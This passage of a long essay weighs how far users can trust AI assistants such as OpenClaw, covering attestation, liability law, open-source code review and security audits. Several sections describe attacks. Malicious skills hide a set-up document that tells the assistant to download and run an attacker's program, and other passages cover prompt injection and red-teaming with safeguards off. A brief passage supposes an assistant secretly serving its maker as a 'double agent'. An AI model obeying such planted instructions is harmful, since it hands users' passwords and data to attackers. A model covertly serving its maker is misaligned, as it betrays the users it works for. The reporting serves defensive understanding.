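In 2025 researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could break protections of this kind. This is a serious problem for attestation, which is meant to keep the operator out, because the operator usually houses the servers. In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, dkg argues that confidential cloud computing rests on "shaky foundations", especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta, and that people who want AI in their chats should run it on their own devices.

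Meta acknowledges part of the problem. It encrypts the main memory of its protected machines, but not the memory on the Nvidia chips or the links between those chips when several work together. To protect the links, Meta relies partly on their speed and on the lack of commercial equipment for intercepting them. It also says it would consider switching off the service if a flaw weakened its guarantees and no fix was coming soon.

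Defenders answer that an imperfect barrier is still worth having. Unmitigated Risk argues that the attacks show there is now "a boundary worth attacking, measuring, and improving". An ordinary server has no such boundary, and an administrator with the right permissions may be able to read a request without touching any hardware.

WhatsApp also makes it hard to target a particular person. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address while the system chooses a server, and an anonymous token shows that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp user without identifying them. A rogue employee who had tampered with one machine could not choose whose messages it received. This gives less protection against the company itself, which could tamper with many machines, though that would involve more people and be harder to hide.

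*Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026), an article for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, compares these systems with end-to-end encrypted messaging. In encrypted messaging, mathematics helps guarantee that the company carrying a message cannot read it. Protected servers also depend on the hardware resisting attack. They are a real improvement for someone worried about curious staff or a stolen database, but someone who fears a determined company, or a government able to compel one, has good reason to keep their data off the company's servers.

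### Who does the checking

Few users will compare two hashes, so their apps do it for them. WhatsApp lets users export a report containing the attestation evidence and the messages they sent for processing, but this feature is off by default. In the systems run by Apple, Google and Meta, the company that operates the servers also writes the software that checks them. That company could release an update that skips the check or copies the messages before encrypting them.

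Outside researchers can take apart a copy of a phone's software and look for a missing check, which they cannot do with a program that exists only on a company's servers. Unmitigated Risk stresses that the user's device, not Apple, decides whether a server is acceptable. However, the device follows rules that Apple wrote, so this helps mainly to the extent that other people examine those rules.

An open-source assistant could do better here than a closed one. If OpenClaw included the check, anyone could read the code that determines whether the e-mail is sent, and a user who hosts it at home could control when that code changes. Users could then check their own end of the connection by reading the published code, and the provider's end through attestation.

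An open-source project cannot arrange this alone, because the provider has to run suitable machines. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 50 defences for AI services and found that customers could not adopt any of the hardware or cryptographic protections against the provider without the provider's cooperation. InfoQ points developers to OpenPCC, an open-source framework for private AI services, but a user of Claude cannot install it on Anthropic's servers.

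In the interview that Constantin reported, Marlinspike said that Claude and ChatGPT "are not operating private services", although he thought the large AI companies could build one. OpenClaw users who choose either model therefore have no such proof of what handles their requests. Closed assistants do not necessarily offer more proof. Meta gives each Muse user a dedicated virtual machine, but this does not by itself prove to the user what software the machine is running.

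### Known software can still be harmful

A server can pass attestation while running software with a dangerous flaw. In July 2026, Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) announced that a researcher called Drinor had earned $150,000 for finding a path traversal flaw in Private Cloud Compute. Such a flaw lets an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to use. Attestation could confirm that a server was running Apple's approved software, but that software contained the flaw.

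Attestation helps once somebody has found a fault. WhatsApp's servers must supply a list of withdrawn software, which Meta reissues every three hours, and the app rejects any server running software on that list. Approval for the basic server software also expires within weeks. On a server without attestation, users have to take the operator's word that it has installed a repair.

The measurement can also cover a model's weights, which gives firmer evidence of which model is answering than statistical tests of its replies. But it cannot show what the model will do. This limit matters more for an assistant that takes actions than for a feature that only summarises messages. Meta says prompt injection, in which a model obeys text in a message or file as if the user had written it, cannot expose data to outsiders through Private Processing because its features share nothing with anyone else.

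The same document describes an exception. When a user asks about recent news, the model may write a search query based on the conversation and send it, unencrypted, out of the protected area to Meta, which passes it to a search company. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each request to five queries, partly because of the risk of prompt injection. Users can see the queries and can turn searching off.

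A personal assistant needs a much wider opening. To answer Priya, it has to send a message worded by the model to an address outside the protected area. The user's device can confirm that the approved software produced the message, but not that the user would have wanted to send it.

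## The view that trust depends on who can be held to account

The assistant might misunderstand its instructions and send Priya a private remark about her. Published code may help explain the mistake, and attestation may identify the program that made it, but neither compensates anyone. Some writers therefore base trust on accountability. In their view, people can rely on an assistant when its maker has something to lose by betraying or neglecting them, because users can sue, regulators can fine it and customers can leave. Most people never check the software in their car or at their bank, and on this view they should not have to check an assistant's either.

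### Friends and services

In *AI and Trust*, the security technologist Schneier (2023) distinguishes interpersonal trust, which is confidence in a friend's character and intentions, from social trust, which is reliance on strangers and organisations to behave predictably. Either a friend or the post office may deliver a parcel across town, but only the post office can do this for millions of people. Diners likewise rely on health codes without knowing anything about the cook. The more reliable such arrangements are, Schneier writes, "the more you can ignore their details."

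Morals and reputation support trust between people who know each other, while laws and security technologies support it between strangers. Published code and attestation are among those technologies, so people who hold this view can accept them. Their only objection is to making each user responsible for the checking.

Schneier expects people to mistake AI assistants for friends, because the assistants converse like people and know intimate things about their users. An assistant might then act as a "double agent" that secretly serves its maker. Schneier proposes regulating the companies that build and control AI, with penalties large enough to change their behaviour.

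A well-behaved company can still build an assistant that is easy to attack. Schneier's updated version of the argument, *AI and Trust* (2025), therefore gives more weight to integrity, which means keeping data and code correct and complete from input to output. Prompt injection is an attack on integrity. Schneier wants governments to set minimum security standards for any AI that interacts with the outside world, which would include every assistant that sends e-mail.

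### Duties like a doctor's or a lawyer's

A lawyer may not use a client's secrets against the client, even if their contract doesn't mention this. *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (Balkin, 2014) proposes a similar duty for online companies. A fiduciary holds something valuable for another person and must manage it with care and in that person's interest. Balkin uses the term "information fiduciary" for one who holds sensitive information. Doctors, lawyers and accountants are already information fiduciaries, and clients can sue them for breaching their duty.

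Online companies, by contrast, may have only the privacy duties they accept in their terms of service, which they often reserve the right to change. Suppose an assistant's maker takes commission from an airline and uses what it knows about its users to sell them worse flights. If its terms never ruled this out, it may not have broken any promise, but it would have breached a duty of loyalty if it owed one.

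Under Balkin's proposal, a company's duties to its users would vary with the service and with how much people have to depend on it, so not every company would owe what a doctor owes. A small company could owe these duties as well as a large one. A company whose assistant reads its user's mail and acts in their name is a strong candidate for them. Balkin later added that the duties should follow the data to other companies that receive it, which would include the model provider if the assistant is a wrapper.

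The law professor Hartzog (2023) urged the US Senate to apply duties of this kind to companies that design language models. Hartzog argued that the usual rules, which require transparency and consent, have not held technology companies accountable. If so, publishing more information, including source code, will not protect users unless somebody can act on it.

Lawmakers and judges have been slow to adopt the idea. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) describes loyalty as an obligation not to self-deal, and notes that privacy law did not yet include such a duty. LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties* notes that no court had recognised an information fiduciary under the common law, and treats the proposal as a model for legislation instead.

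Khan and Pozen, the best-known critics, argue in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* that the proposal would solve few of the problems with online platforms, and only by weakening directors' duties to shareholders or the principles of fiduciary law (quoted in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, 2021). Directors cannot easily be loyal to users if shareholders profit from exploiting those users. This conflict is sharpest for companies that depend on advertising. A company that charges for its assistant has less reason to work against its users, although commissions could still tempt it to.

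### Who owns the models and the computing

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Nature* in 2024 that "open" AI often does not change who holds power. They accept that the most open systems let outsiders examine, reuse and extend a model. But building and running AI at scale also requires data, labour and computing power, and publishing a model does not distribute these more widely. Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes an earlier paper in which they wrote that the necessary resources are "currently pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies". They object to applying the promises of open-source software to AI, which depends on these resources much more than ordinary programs do.

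OpenClaw's users can switch from Claude to ChatGPT in the settings, but most of the strongest models belong to a handful of companies, which set the prices and terms. Even users who install NVIDIA's open alternative at home depend on NVIDIA for the model and any improved version of it.

Their argument is mainly about who controls the industry, but a user may care more about who can read their mail. Open weights do shift power to the user, because a company cannot read requests that never leave the user's house or withdraw a model the user has already downloaded. But the user has no say in what the company trains next. Schneier wants universities, non-profit groups or governments to build "public models", which would be answerable to the public through politics. A company's open-source model does not qualify, since the public can modify it but has no authority over the company.

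### What accountability gives users now

Some legal protection already exists. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask a company for a copy of the data it holds about them, have errors corrected, request deletion, complain to a regulator and claim compensation for harm. Priya has these rights too, although she never chose the assistant. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers about how they use data, including through published privacy promises.

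Contracts help most when the customer can negotiate. A business may be able to insist on deletion dates or inspections, but an individual usually has to accept the standard terms. Outside audits can protect people who cannot negotiate. The audits of WhatsApp's private AI features led to fixes that users did not have to request, although Meta chose and paid the auditors.

OpenClaw's foundation is responsible for less than a company that stores its users' mail, because it never receives their data and so cannot sell or lose it. The model provider does receive the data, and users keep whatever rights they have against it when they use its model through an open-source program. But if the local program itself causes harm, users may have nobody to hold liable.

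### Software that comes "as is"

Under the MIT licence, which covers OpenClaw, the authors supply the program "as is", give no warranty and disclaim liability for damage from its use. Other common open-source licences have similar terms. Volunteers have good reason to want them, since a single lawsuit could cost far more than a free project brings in. Companies that sell software often disclaim liability as well, but the law limits how much they can exclude.

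Those limits are about to become stricter in the EU. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Manufacturers will be liable for certain kinds of damage from defects even if they were not careless. The law firm Reed Smith notes that failing to provide security updates can be a defect, and that companies cannot escape this liability by contract.

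The directive does not apply to open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* says lawmakers exempted it to avoid hampering innovation and research. The licence's disclaimer therefore keeps most of its force for non-commercial projects, though national law may still limit it. A free program can still be commercial, and IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data sometimes counts as commercial activity.

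Suppose a user asks an assistant to tidy a disk, and a defect makes it delete the only copies of their family photographs. Under the directive, the destruction of personal files counts as damage. A company that sold the assistant would have to pay for the losses, though a court could reduce the amount if the user was partly at fault, perhaps for switching off a safeguard. If the user had downloaded the same program from a non-commercial project, they would have no claim against the project under the directive. A company that had built the program into its own product would be liable for the program's defects too.

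The user might also have a claim against the model provider. According to the directive's preamble, which Lexaris reproduces, software counts as a product even when people use it over the internet. Courts judging whether a product is defective must also consider how it may be affected by other products that people can be expected to use with it. But the user would have to show that the model was defective, and courts have yet to decide when a model's bad choice amounts to a defect.

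Many harms that an assistant could cause fall outside the directive. It covers the destruction or corruption of data but not a leak in itself, for which the user would have to rely on data-protection law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that the directive also excludes purely financial losses. In October 2026 the bank JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give an AI agent their login details would have to bear any losses themselves.

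Users also depend on their own country's legislation. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, found that five days before the rules were due to apply, Austria's government had not yet submitted the necessary bill to parliament. The EU had planned a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the gaps this left, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to one system. A wrapper raises this difficulty. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported that members of the European Parliament were divided over reviving the withdrawn rules.

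### Security duties for open-source projects

Product liability helps people after they are harmed. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is meant to prevent some of that harm by making manufacturers keep their software secure. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report serious incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting. Most other duties begin in December 2027, and manufacturers will generally have to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years. BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's Obligations for Open Source Software* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or, for a company, 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover.

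According to the European Commission, manufacturers' duties do not apply to open-source software that its makers do not monetise. An organisation that sustains such a project for commercial use by others may instead be an "open-source software steward". Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report serious incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting, but regulators cannot fine them. GitHub's *What the EU's new software legislation means for developers* (2024) notes that certain foundations can be stewards. OpenClaw's foundation has paid staff, and companies use its program, so it seems to fit the description.

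Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises guidance that the Commission adopted in July 2026. Under the guidance, those who control an open-source program's releases are responsible for it, so contributing a fix does not make a volunteer responsible. Donations do not make a project commercial unless they are really a price for access, so OpenAI's gifts to OpenClaw would probably not turn the foundation into a manufacturer. A project that required users' personal data for purposes such as advertising would lose its exemption, even if it charged nothing.

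The act treats a manufacturer's own remote processing as part of its product. If a company sells an assistant as an app and designs the servers behind it, its duties cover those servers too. OpenClaw's developers did not design the servers that run Claude, so even if the foundation were a manufacturer, its duties would probably not cover those servers in the same way.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also exempts AI systems released under open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, banned or required to disclose that they are AI. An open-source assistant that writes to people like Priya may therefore have to make clear to them that they are dealing with a machine. Botmonster Tech's *EU AI Act rules and deadlines for developers in 2026* (2026) reports that the bans and labelling rules already apply, but that lawmakers have postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027.

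These exemptions protect volunteers from duties they could not afford to meet, but leave users with fewer remedies. Maris, a policy analyst at the Open Source Initiative, told developers in a 2025 mailing-list discussion that those outside the scope of the Cyber Resilience Act cannot be fined under it. Maris was less sure whether companies that use their code could sue them under national law.

### Evidence that someone broke a promise

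Defenders of open source reply that people can enforce a promise only if they can find out that it was broken. If a company secretly keeps copies of its users' e-mails after promising not to, users have no reason to complain, and regulators may have no reason to investigate. The Jordan Open Source Association (JOSA) argues that without visibility, the misuse of personal data stays hidden. Schneier accepts the general point, since the laws in that proposal would need "the ability to recognize when those laws are being broken."

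Published code can supply some of the evidence needed to hold a developer to account. If an assistant's privacy policy rules out sending contacts to advertisers but its code sends them, any programmer can document the breach before users notice any harm. A public repository normally also records when each change was added and under whose account, which could help a court decide who was responsible.

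Under the new liability directive, a person with a plausible claim can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The court can make a similar presumption when a case is too technically complex for the user to prove, if the user shows that a defect was likely. Disclosure can include evidence from the provider's servers that published code cannot reveal. But a person can use these powers only after suffering damage, suspecting the cause and gathering enough facts to bring a claim.

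At present, users often cannot get both evidence of a fault and compensation for it. A non-commercial project may publish everything they need to prove a fault but owe them nothing, while a company may owe them compensation but withhold the evidence. A company that sells an assistant and also publishes its code offers both, because the exemption for open source does not cover commercial products.

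### What the label does for people who never read the code

People who do not read code may still trust an assistant more because its maker calls it open source. Experiments on the effect of this label are hard to find. The closest parallel is *Secrecy, Flagging, and Paranoia Revisited*, a study of how people judge communication tools with different descriptions. Participants thought a tool described as "encrypted" or "military-grade encrypted" was more suitable for privacy-sensitive tasks than one described as "secure". The more precise term "end-to-end encrypted" had no such effect, although it describes a stronger guarantee than "encrypted" alone.

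The study suggests that a technical label can raise people's confidence without telling them much about their protection. "Open source" might work the same way, but it might also mean nothing to most people, or make them worry that criminals can read the code. *Why Commercial Open Source Is Not a Trust Model*, an essay by the e-mail provider CodaMail, argues that users read a chain of guarantees into the term, the first being that experts have reviewed the code. CodaMail offers no data and has an interest in criticising competitors that advertise their openness.

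## Do people read the code, and do they find what is wrong?

Everyone agrees that OpenClaw's users may read its code, but people disagree about how many do and whether those readers find the problems that matter. Khoj's makers treated being able to read code as enough, while NanoClaw's developer says that nobody has reviewed all of OpenClaw. People who rely on courts and regulators would rather not let users' safety depend on whether readers find the problems.

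### Many eyes and Heartbleed

The programmer Eric Raymond summed up the hopeful view in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, a late-1990s essay about how volunteers built the Linux operating system: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He meant that when enough people test and work on a program, someone will soon run into each fault and someone will see how to fix it.

The standard counterexample is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that a large share of websites used to encrypt their traffic. To check that a connection was still alive, one computer could send another a short message, state its length, and ask for it back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length, so an attacker could send one letter, claim that it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive the letter followed by whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords. Anyone could read the faulty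 code from its release in March 2012, but the public did not learn of the flaw until April 2014, after two teams of security researchers had found it independently.

Only a handful of people maintained OpenSSL at the time, and donations brought in around $2,000 a year. Raymond's defenders can fairly say that the slogan requires "enough" eyeballs and OpenSSL did not have them. But users had no way of knowing that, and many assumed such important code must have plenty of readers.

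### OpenClaw's 1,309 reports

OpenClaw's record gives a better idea of how much attention one assistant has received. Between 10 January and 30 April 2026, OpenClaw counted 1,309 security advisories, about twelve a day. These are reports of possible flaws filed through GitHub, which hosts its code. The maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 that reporters had marked as critical, the maintainers published 14 and closed 95.

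The published advisories show that many people have examined at least parts of the program. Steinberger says this is partly because a published flaw in such a famous project is "a career trophy". The same incentive also produces bad reports. Some people reported as flaws that the assistant runs commands, which it is meant to do, or that a setting is dangerous when it is already labelled that way.

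The maintainers judge reports against a public document that describes whom the program is supposed to trust. OpenClaw's design assumes one trusted person per assistant, so the maintainers will close a report that a colleague who shares an assistant can also use its tools, though a user might still consider this a danger. GitHub normally keeps rejected reports private, so the maintainers' decisions are hard to check, but a researcher who disagrees can publish the finding elsewhere.

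The paper *Agents of Chaos* describes serious failures that twenty researchers found by attacking six OpenClaw assistants for two weeks. Steinberger publicly objected that the researchers had switched off the safeguards and given the assistants broad access to their computers, so the results did not represent what users get by default. The paper now acknowledges that the safeguards were off.

The published total does not measure danger well either. JFrog, which sells tools for managing software, reported in its *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* that only 12% of the known vulnerabilities it analysed were highly exploitable in real business environments. Many of OpenClaw's 535 may likewise need unusual settings before an attacker can use them.

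### Who found the flaws, and when

*AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* (Fort, February 2026) counts who received credit for OpenClaw's first 73 published security advisories. Fort is chief scientist at AISLE, a security firm whose AI system found 15 of them. A GitHub user called vincentkoc came second with nine. No other named source had more than six, and people outside the top six shared 31 credits.

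The most serious flaw AISLE found was in an extension that lets people phone the assistant. The extension checked callers against a list of permitted numbers, but it compared only the ends of the numbers and didn't reject callers who had none. Since a blank matches the end of any number, an anonymous caller could get through and use the assistant's tools. A user who phoned only from their own number would never have noticed the mistake, but someone reading the code could see it. Defenders of openness have this kind of discovery in mind.

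However, most of the checking came after people had given the program access to their e-mail. Fort wrote that millions of people were already running OpenClaw and that "very few have actually been auditing it". Other researchers had found more than 42,000 copies exposed to the public internet, 93% of them open to attack through their default settings. AISLE profits from such alarm, but the order of events is still clear enough.

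A broader professional review did not come until September. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-written summary of the project's own account, Trail of Bits confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of high severity, 16 of medium and six of low. In some cases the program checked permission for one thing and then acted on another, or lost track of permissions as a request passed through several steps. The auditors also concluded that a long-running task must stop using a permission as soon as the user withdraws it. OpenClaw fixed every flaw that needed action.

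The audit found nothing critical, which is encouraging after AISLE's results in February. But the software had changed a great deal by the time of the audit, and the two teams worked differently, so the figures do not prove that it had become safer. OpenAI, which employs Steinberger, set up the programme that the audit was part of. This does not make the findings wrong, since Trail of Bits has its own reputation to protect, but the audit is not an example of many independent users checking the code.

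The credits do not show who was paid or which tools each person used, and some of the smaller contributors may well have been ordinary users. Still, the largest source was a security firm with an AI system, and Praetorian, another security firm, also used AI to find high-severity flaws in OpenClaw. Vincent Koc, now the foundation's chief architect, said in GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* that he had turned to security work to get Steinberger's attention.

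OpenClaw attracted these people because it was famous. Finding a flaw in an assistant with a few hundred users won't advance anyone's career, so its code may have no outside readers even if it is just as public. The scrutiny of OpenClaw is therefore weak evidence that people examine its many smaller imitators, even those that advertise openness in the same words.

### Code that changes faster than people can read it

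Even a complete review goes out of date. According to GitHub, OpenClaw's developers recorded more than 80,000 commits, or saved changes, between the project's start in November 2025 and 26 August 2026, an average of more than 250 a day. NanoClaw's makers think a reader needs one to two weeks to understand OpenClaw. At that rate, its developers would make some 2,000 to 4,000 further changes in that time. Many would be trivial, but the reader would have to look at them to know which.

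AI tools write much of this new code. Some contributors submitted several hundred proposed changes each, and Steinberger calls these submissions "prompt requests". Some submissions came from people with no programming background who wanted to solve a particular problem. Free software's supporters hoped for this broad participation, but it also means that the author of a change may not understand it.

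Maintainers increasingly use AI to check this work. Val Alexander, one of OpenClaw's maintainers, runs GitHub's Copilot on every AI-written change. The team has also had to reconsider whom it trusts. It used to display badges for accepted changes, but some people copied other contributors' work to earn them and look reliable. The maintainers now look for evidence that contributors have thought about their changes, such as screenshots of tests or a transcript of their conversation with the AI.

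### Asking a model to read it

AI can also read code for users. Someone who has never programmed can give a model OpenClaw's repository and ask whether the program sends Priya's e-mail anywhere other than the chosen provider. The model can search for where the program contacts other computers, trace what data reaches each one, and give the file and line for each transmission. This weakens the objection that published code is useful only to programmers. It also gives open assistants an advantage, because users of a closed assistant have no source code to give a model.

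Models can find faults that people miss. Ticong (2026) reports in *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* that Anthropic's Claude found 493 security issues in 25 open-source projects. One had gone unnoticed for 21 years, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a 23-year-old flaw that its models found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. These discoveries support the use of AI review and suggest that two decades of human reading are not always enough to find a flaw.

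A model's failure to find a problem is harder to interpret than a problem it reports. If a model flags a line in OpenClaw that sends data to an unexpected address, the user can show that line to a programmer or another model, but if it flags nothing, the user cannot tell whether it searched well. Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* quotes the maintainer of a project that had paid for an audit the year before and that countless people had since examined with AI. A further review with a more specialised model and human experts found nine new vulnerabilities in four days.

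False alarms are a problem too. OpenAI says its models produce many of them, so Trail of Bits' engineers checked every security issue by hand before sending it to a project. They reproduced each fault, compared it with the project's documentation, removed duplicates and reconsidered the fault's severity. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* adds that models without guidance tend to rate everything as critical. A user who cannot read code has no easy way to do the same checks on a list of twenty alarming faults.

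The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws in January 2026 after receiving a flood of plausible but worthless reports. Even professionals can be too trusting of fixes suggested by AI. In a JFrog survey of 1,508 security, development and operations staff, 23% of developers said they would treat an AI-suggested security fix as close to final after only a quick review.

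Someone who runs OpenClaw with Claude and also asks Claude to check the code depends on Anthropic for both the assistant's model and the review. Having a second model from another company check the code reduces that dependence.

Reading code may not be the best way to find some faults. Trail of Bits' engineers asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber to look for remotely exploitable bugs in zlib, a heavily reviewed library for compressing data. The model used fuzzing instead of reading through the source, building a system that fed the library malformed input and checked for failures. This took less than a day, and Trail of Bits estimates that one of its specialists would have needed two to three weeks. Source code makes such tests easier to build, but people can also fuzz programs without it.

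### Finding outruns fixing

Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw through Patch the Planet, a programme it launched with OpenAI in June 2026 to help open-source maintainers fix faults in their software as well as find them. In the first week, Trail of Bits worked on 19 projects and found hundreds of bugs. Its engineers submitted 64 sets of changes, 37 of which maintainers had accepted, and filed 51 public reports, 19 of which had led to a fix. These totals leave out much of the private work. The maintainers of aiohttp, a networking library, wrote and released eight fixes within hours.

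Few projects can keep up that pace. Trail of Bits writes that "finding the bugs is now the easy part." In early November, the programme's public tracker covered 72 codebases and 2,055 reported issues. About two-thirds of the issues (1,376) had no patch yet. Engineers had written patches for the other 679, and maintainers had accepted 472 of these.

Anthropic is also trying to reduce the burden. *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026) describes a free scanner that sends maintainers proposed fixes along with its reports. Someone still has to check that each fix is correct and doesn't break anything else. OpenClaw has paid staff and engineers on loan from large companies to do this. A volunteer who maintains a small assistant may receive as many reports per line of code and have nobody to share them with.

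Attackers can also use the same models to search the same code for any flaw that hasn't been repaired. A repair can help them too, because a public change shows where the mistake was. *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes attacks on servers running Gitea, an open-source program for hosting code. A working method of attack appeared in public the day after Gitea released a patch for a critical flaw. Criminals adapted it, broke into servers that had not been updated, and stole code and passwords.

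Delays in installing fixes affect self-hosted assistants more than those that run in a company's cloud. Meta can repair Muse for every user at once, whereas each OpenClaw user has to install the update. A user who updates the same day benefits from everyone who searches the code for faults, but one who doesn't update for six months may be worse off than if nobody had searched, because by then attackers have a public list of the program's weaknesses.

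### Accidents and deliberate choices

Most of this evidence concerns accidents that let an intruder in. A privacy-minded user may care more about what the program does when it works as its makers intended. For example, an assistant might be designed to send the names of its user's contacts to an advertising company every night. A security auditor looking for ways to break in might not mention this, because no intruder is involved. Most of AISLE's findings concerned who could give OpenClaw commands. A user cannot learn from AISLE's list or OpenClaw's 535 published advisories how carefully anyone has looked for such unwelcome behaviour.

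Looking for code that sends users' data where it shouldn't go should be easier in one respect than looking for security flaws, because a reader has to find where data leaves the program but doesn't have to imagine how an attacker might misuse an obscure function. Users who control their own machine can also watch its network traffic, which may reveal an unexpected destination even if they never open the code. Encryption can make it hard to see what the program sent there, but readers can often find out from the source code.

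A case from July 2026 shows that outsiders can expose a hidden data flow in public code. According to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, someone copied the entire source of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published it under a nearly identical name. The copy contained an extra function that fetched a second program from the attacker's server and ran it. The function was called log_action, which sounds like ordinary record-keeping. The second program searched more than a hundred places on the computer for passwords and access keys and sent what it found to the attacker.

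Researchers at Zenity Labs were running a large batch of skills in a controlled environment when they saw one collecting passwords. They discovered the theft from the skill's behavior rather than by reading its source, but the public code and its history then helped them work out precisely what the attacker had done, including the day each harmful line appeared.

The culprit here was an impostor, so the case does not show that readers would catch an assistant's established maker doing something similar. Catching an established maker would be better evidence for the argument that openness deters makers. An established maker could also describe the transmission as diagnostics, which would not be a plausible explanation for an impostor's password-stealing code. If nobody ever catches a maker, it may be because makers behave well when others can see their code, or because nobody has looked.

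### Malicious skills that anyone could read

The attacker who copied Paperclip relied on skills to reach people. A skill is mostly plain-language instructions, so it is much easier to read than the assistant's own code. The attacker's skills first appeared on 5 July as exact copies of Paperclip's genuine ones on skills.sh, a public directory run by the cloud company Vercel. On 11 July the attacker added harmful instructions, and that day the skills reached eighth place on the site's list of trending skills. They were still trending when Zenity Labs noticed them on 1 August.

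The main file of each skill described a legitimate task. The harmful command was in a separate set-up document, which the assistant would open only if it needed to install Paperclip. That document told the assistant to download and run a program from the attacker's server, and not to use the real Paperclip installer. Anyone who opened the document could see the command, but it was written for the model to read. A user who had read every file on 6 July would have found nothing wrong with the skills.

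The same attacker also uploaded two packages to PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Defenders caught the first in under two hours and the second within an hour. Anyone could examine both the packages and the skills, but nobody had stopped the skills in three weeks. The packages were caught sooner because Amazon's scanning service and a researcher named Kamil Mańkowski were routinely checking new PyPI packages.

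Several security firms have tried to measure the wider problem. Pogorelec reports a count by the security company Acronis, and Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* gives a percentage. Their figures, and those of JFrog and Zenity Labs, look inconsistent until one sees what each firm counted:

| Who counted | What they counted | Result | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acronis, as Pogorelec reports | OpenClaw skills that posed as utilities and delivered malware | More than 575 | How many people installed them |
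| JFrog | Malicious skills on ClawHub and skills.sh, after removing many false alarms | 969 | How many people installed them |
| Zenity Labs | Installations of one family of skills on skills.sh | More than 1.7 million | How many different people were involved |
| Bitdefender | The share of OpenClaw skills behaving maliciously, among those it analysed in the first week of February 2026 | About 17% | Whether the share later rose or fell |

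ClawHub is OpenClaw's marketplace for skills. SecurityWeek reports that Acronis traced the skills it found there to 13 accounts, two of which had posted 334 and 199. Those two accounts posted about nine-tenths of the total, so the total is better evidence of how easily one person could flood the marketplace than of how many criminals were using it. JFrog's larger figure covers two marketplaces and probably includes some of the same skills, so adding the two figures would probably count those skills twice.

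Zenity Labs' figure is the most alarming, but it is also the easiest to misread because the site counts installations, so one person who installs six related skills adds six to the total. Some installations also happened before the skills became harmful. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills target OpenClaw users* gives a much smaller number, almost 7,000 downloads for a single ClawHub publisher, but that was enough to place the publisher's skills among the marketplace's most popular. Popularity did not protect users in either case.

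TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity Labs found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, along with hundreds of package names that someone had reserved but left empty, apparently for later attacks.

After the first reports in February 2026, ClawHub began to scan skills automatically and block those that looked malicious. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five harmful skills that the scanners had let through between February and May, including two that stole information from Macs. OpenClaw removed them. The scanners also wrongly flagged some skills, and in one month OpenClaw handled about 460 appeals from their authors.

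### What would settle the question

The number of flaws found cannot show how many remain. A project could give users better evidence by publishing which files competent people have read, in which version, and what they were looking for. It could also report how long each flaw was in the code before someone found it, and how long users took to install the fix.

A controlled experiment could test the claim about hidden data flows. Researchers could add an undocumented transmission of dummy data to an open assistant's source and releases, then measure how long outsiders took to report it. They could repeat this with a less popular open assistant, and with a closed one whose users can watch its network traffic but cannot read its source. They would need the maintainers' consent. In 2021 the maintainers of Linux barred the University of Minnesota from contributing after researchers there submitted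 deliberately flawed changes without permission.

People who never read code would have good reason to rely on those who do if outsiders reported the transmission within days in both open assistants but took months in the closed one. If outsiders were quick only with the famous open assistant, much of the credit now given to its licence should go to its popularity.

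## Is the published code the code that runs?

Most users never directly run the OpenClaw source code published on GitHub. They run a package that someone built from it or, with a hosted assistant, a program on a server they cannot see. Some makers also publish the system prompt they say their model receives. In each case, the published text can differ from what is actually used, either accidentally or deliberately.

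### From the repository to the user's machine

Users usually install OpenClaw from npm, the main public library of JavaScript software. The package there contains code that build tools have translated, merged and compressed, so much of it looks nothing like what the developers wrote. *Review Request* (Rix, 2026) proposes adding OpenClaw to Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system. A licence scan of the package labelled 55,191 files "Unknown or generated". The reviewer, Jonathan Steffan, explained that these were build output and compressed code, which is normal for a program of this kind. The package also contained more than 200 packages by other developers.

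Rix took the finished package from npm instead of building one from the repository, so Fedora's users get whatever npm's copy contains. OpenClaw passed the review, but this does not show that npm's copy matches the code on GitHub.

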